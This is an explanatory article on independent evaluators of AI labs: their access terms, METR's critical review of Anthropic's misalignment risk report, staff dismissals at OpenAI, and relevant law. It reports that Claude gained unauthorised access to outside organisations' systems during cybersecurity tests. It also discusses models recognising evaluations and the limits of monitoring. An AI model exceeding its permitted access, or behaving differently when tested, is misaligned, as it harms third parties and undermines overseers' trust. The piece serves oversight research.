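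Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its compute costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR also took no payment for its recent study of research at Anthropic, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

The companies also have different powers over publication. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot ask Apollo Research to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

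Transluce faces a stricter limit, because it cannot publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Inside access matters most for these models, since outsiders can already test the released ones, but the public will learn the least about them. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This may lead to changes inside OpenAI, but telling an overseer privately doesn't guarantee them. Regulators knew of the possible risk from the drug rosiglitazone before the public did, and it stayed on sale.

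Both groups can tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so outsiders will at least know if OpenAI turned down a reasonable request.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Von Arx's objection is important because conversations can reveal problems that nobody thought to write down. But Transluce can still learn a lot about the quality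 of OpenAI's tests from the tests and transcripts themselves.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this conclusion for METR. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, without the access Anthropic announced in October, and called their review relatively lightweight.

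Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion largely on three arguments. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly. The second is that they are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has missed. The third is that if a model is misaligned in some way, monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

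Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" in the second argument with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests of the current ones. Each line alone supports a weaker conclusion. Their combined strength depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the odds of such a misalignment start at even, and each line of evidence divides them by four. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4%. If they share a flaw, such as models recognising tests, together they may be worth little more than one line of evidence, which leaves a probability of about 20%.

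Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable of causing a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal report contained examples withheld from the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

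Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review, so it was not fully independent. But Anthropic removed nothing, and its comments led METR to make only minor changes to wording and method, which did not affect the conclusions. Anthropic's report had already listed some of the same weaknesses as limitations, including that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capability soon goes out of date. METR published its review three months after the date it covered, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model.

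### What closer access added

For its next assessment, METR had access to far more than a report. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staff numbers.

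METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Using the same access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. That judgement depends on what was happening inside the company, so an evaluator could hardly have reached it by questioning the models.

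The assessment took about six months of one person's time. That is little work for a check on a very large company, given that Bayer sometimes spent between 18 and 48 person-months checking one drug target. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers must take much of the assessment on trust, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason for someone else to examine it too.

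Preparing material for an outsider can also expose a company's mistakes. In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some that also involved internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missed transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident in them.

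The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by that model and judged the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had not yet found the January incident, so METR could not take it into account. The incident was relevant evidence, but it might not have changed METR's conclusion, since it happened in a flawed test rather than in public use.

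### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors who rely on interviews need staff to feel able to speak to them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter a week later denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

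ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was part of his job. The letter said Balesni, who worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

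OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the three researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers fear that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety. Employees who are unsure what counts as a breach may also tell assessors nothing.

Written rules could help, because an employee whom OpenAI has approved to speak to Apollo Research on a particular subject has less reason to fear punishment for doing so. But an employee with a serious concern may not be on the approved list. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on the list, so that employee cannot raise the concern privately with Apollo Research.

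### Whether outside assessors can hold a company to account

Amodei compared the new evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

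The objection about authority is hard to answer. Regulators could take rosiglitazone off the market, while METR can only publish its findings and hope that someone acts on them. The evidence on whether social ties soften reviews is mixed. METR's October review was quite critical of Anthropic, but nobody can know whether less friendly reviewers would have been harsher.

The number of staff needed looks like a smaller problem if assessments stay the size of METR's latest one. About eight full-time people could do fifteen assessments a year, enough to cover three subjects at each of five companies. Finding eight people with the right expertise and no ties to the companies may be much harder than paying them.

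Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against accepted standards. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence about risk, so that many researchers can argue about it and eventually agree on standards. Private assessments cannot replace that debate, although they can cover evidence that a company has good reason to keep secret.

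### What the law requires

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. Both companies describe them as part of their pledges under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. The law, signed in July 2026, makes it the first US state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But if auditors have no better methods by 2028, they may be able to check only whether a company followed its own procedures.

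The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models. The office can appoint independent experts to do this and can request access to a model, including its source code. These powers belong to the regulator and give universities and nonprofits no right of their own to enter a company.

A voluntary code of practice published alongside the Act asks developers of the most capable models to arrange outside evaluations, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules on safety and disclosure. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers only if they are employees. An American evaluator who finds something embarrassing mostly has to rely on its contract with the company for protection.

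### Why the assessors are not universities

The terms of the arrangements largely explain why universities are absent. Transluce announced its pilot about three weeks before its staff were due to start. A legal agreement between Merck and a university can take several months to a year, and the Alignment Project took about five months to choose its grant recipients. A university that needed both an agreement and a grant could miss several generations of models.

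Assessors also need to be able to work full time inside the company for weeks or months. A nonprofit can assign staff to this, but professors have to teach, and doctoral students need their own publications. A student who spent six weeks studying an internal OpenAI model under the same terms as Transluce could not publish the results. Many universities refuse contracts that let a sponsor block publication, so the student might not be allowed to take part.

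A small organisation can keep information confidential more easily than a department where people share offices and discuss their work freely. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These could be awkward for students, many of whom hope to work at an AI company. Kantamneni, for instance, went to Anthropic after helping to lead the MIT study of sparse autoencoders.

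A university institute with full-time evaluators could still do this work, though it would look much more like METR than like a typical computer science department. The Duke Clinical Research Institute did similar work in medicine when it re-examined GSK's RECORD trial using confidential patient records, but it had permanent staff with the right experience, and the FDA had ordered the review.

Academics can help without working inside the companies. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). University researchers could develop such tests on open-weight models and give them to evaluators to run on the companies' internal models.

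Statisticians could also help evaluators estimate how much a company's monitoring misses. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. However, a search that detected only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same partner, so finding them is little evidence of whether the search can detect a different kind of incident.

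A better method is the one ecologists use to estimate how many animals live in an area. Suppose a company's monitor finds 80 cases of misbehaviour, and outsiders who search the same transcripts independently find 50, of which the monitor had caught 40. The monitor caught 80% of the outsiders' cases, so if it caught the same share of all cases, there were 100 in total. The two searches found 90 different cases between them, so both missed about 10. The true number would be higher if the subtlest cases were hard for both to find. Working out how much higher would suit a university statistician.

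Finally, academics could give second opinions on evidence the public cannot see. During RECOVERY, an independent committee examined interim results hidden from the Oxford team and advised them on what to do. Anthropic could similarly let two or three academics sign a confidentiality agreement, read the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment, and publish whether they would have reached the same conclusion. The review would take days rather than months, and with so few people bound to secrecy, there would be little risk of helping Anthropic's competitors.
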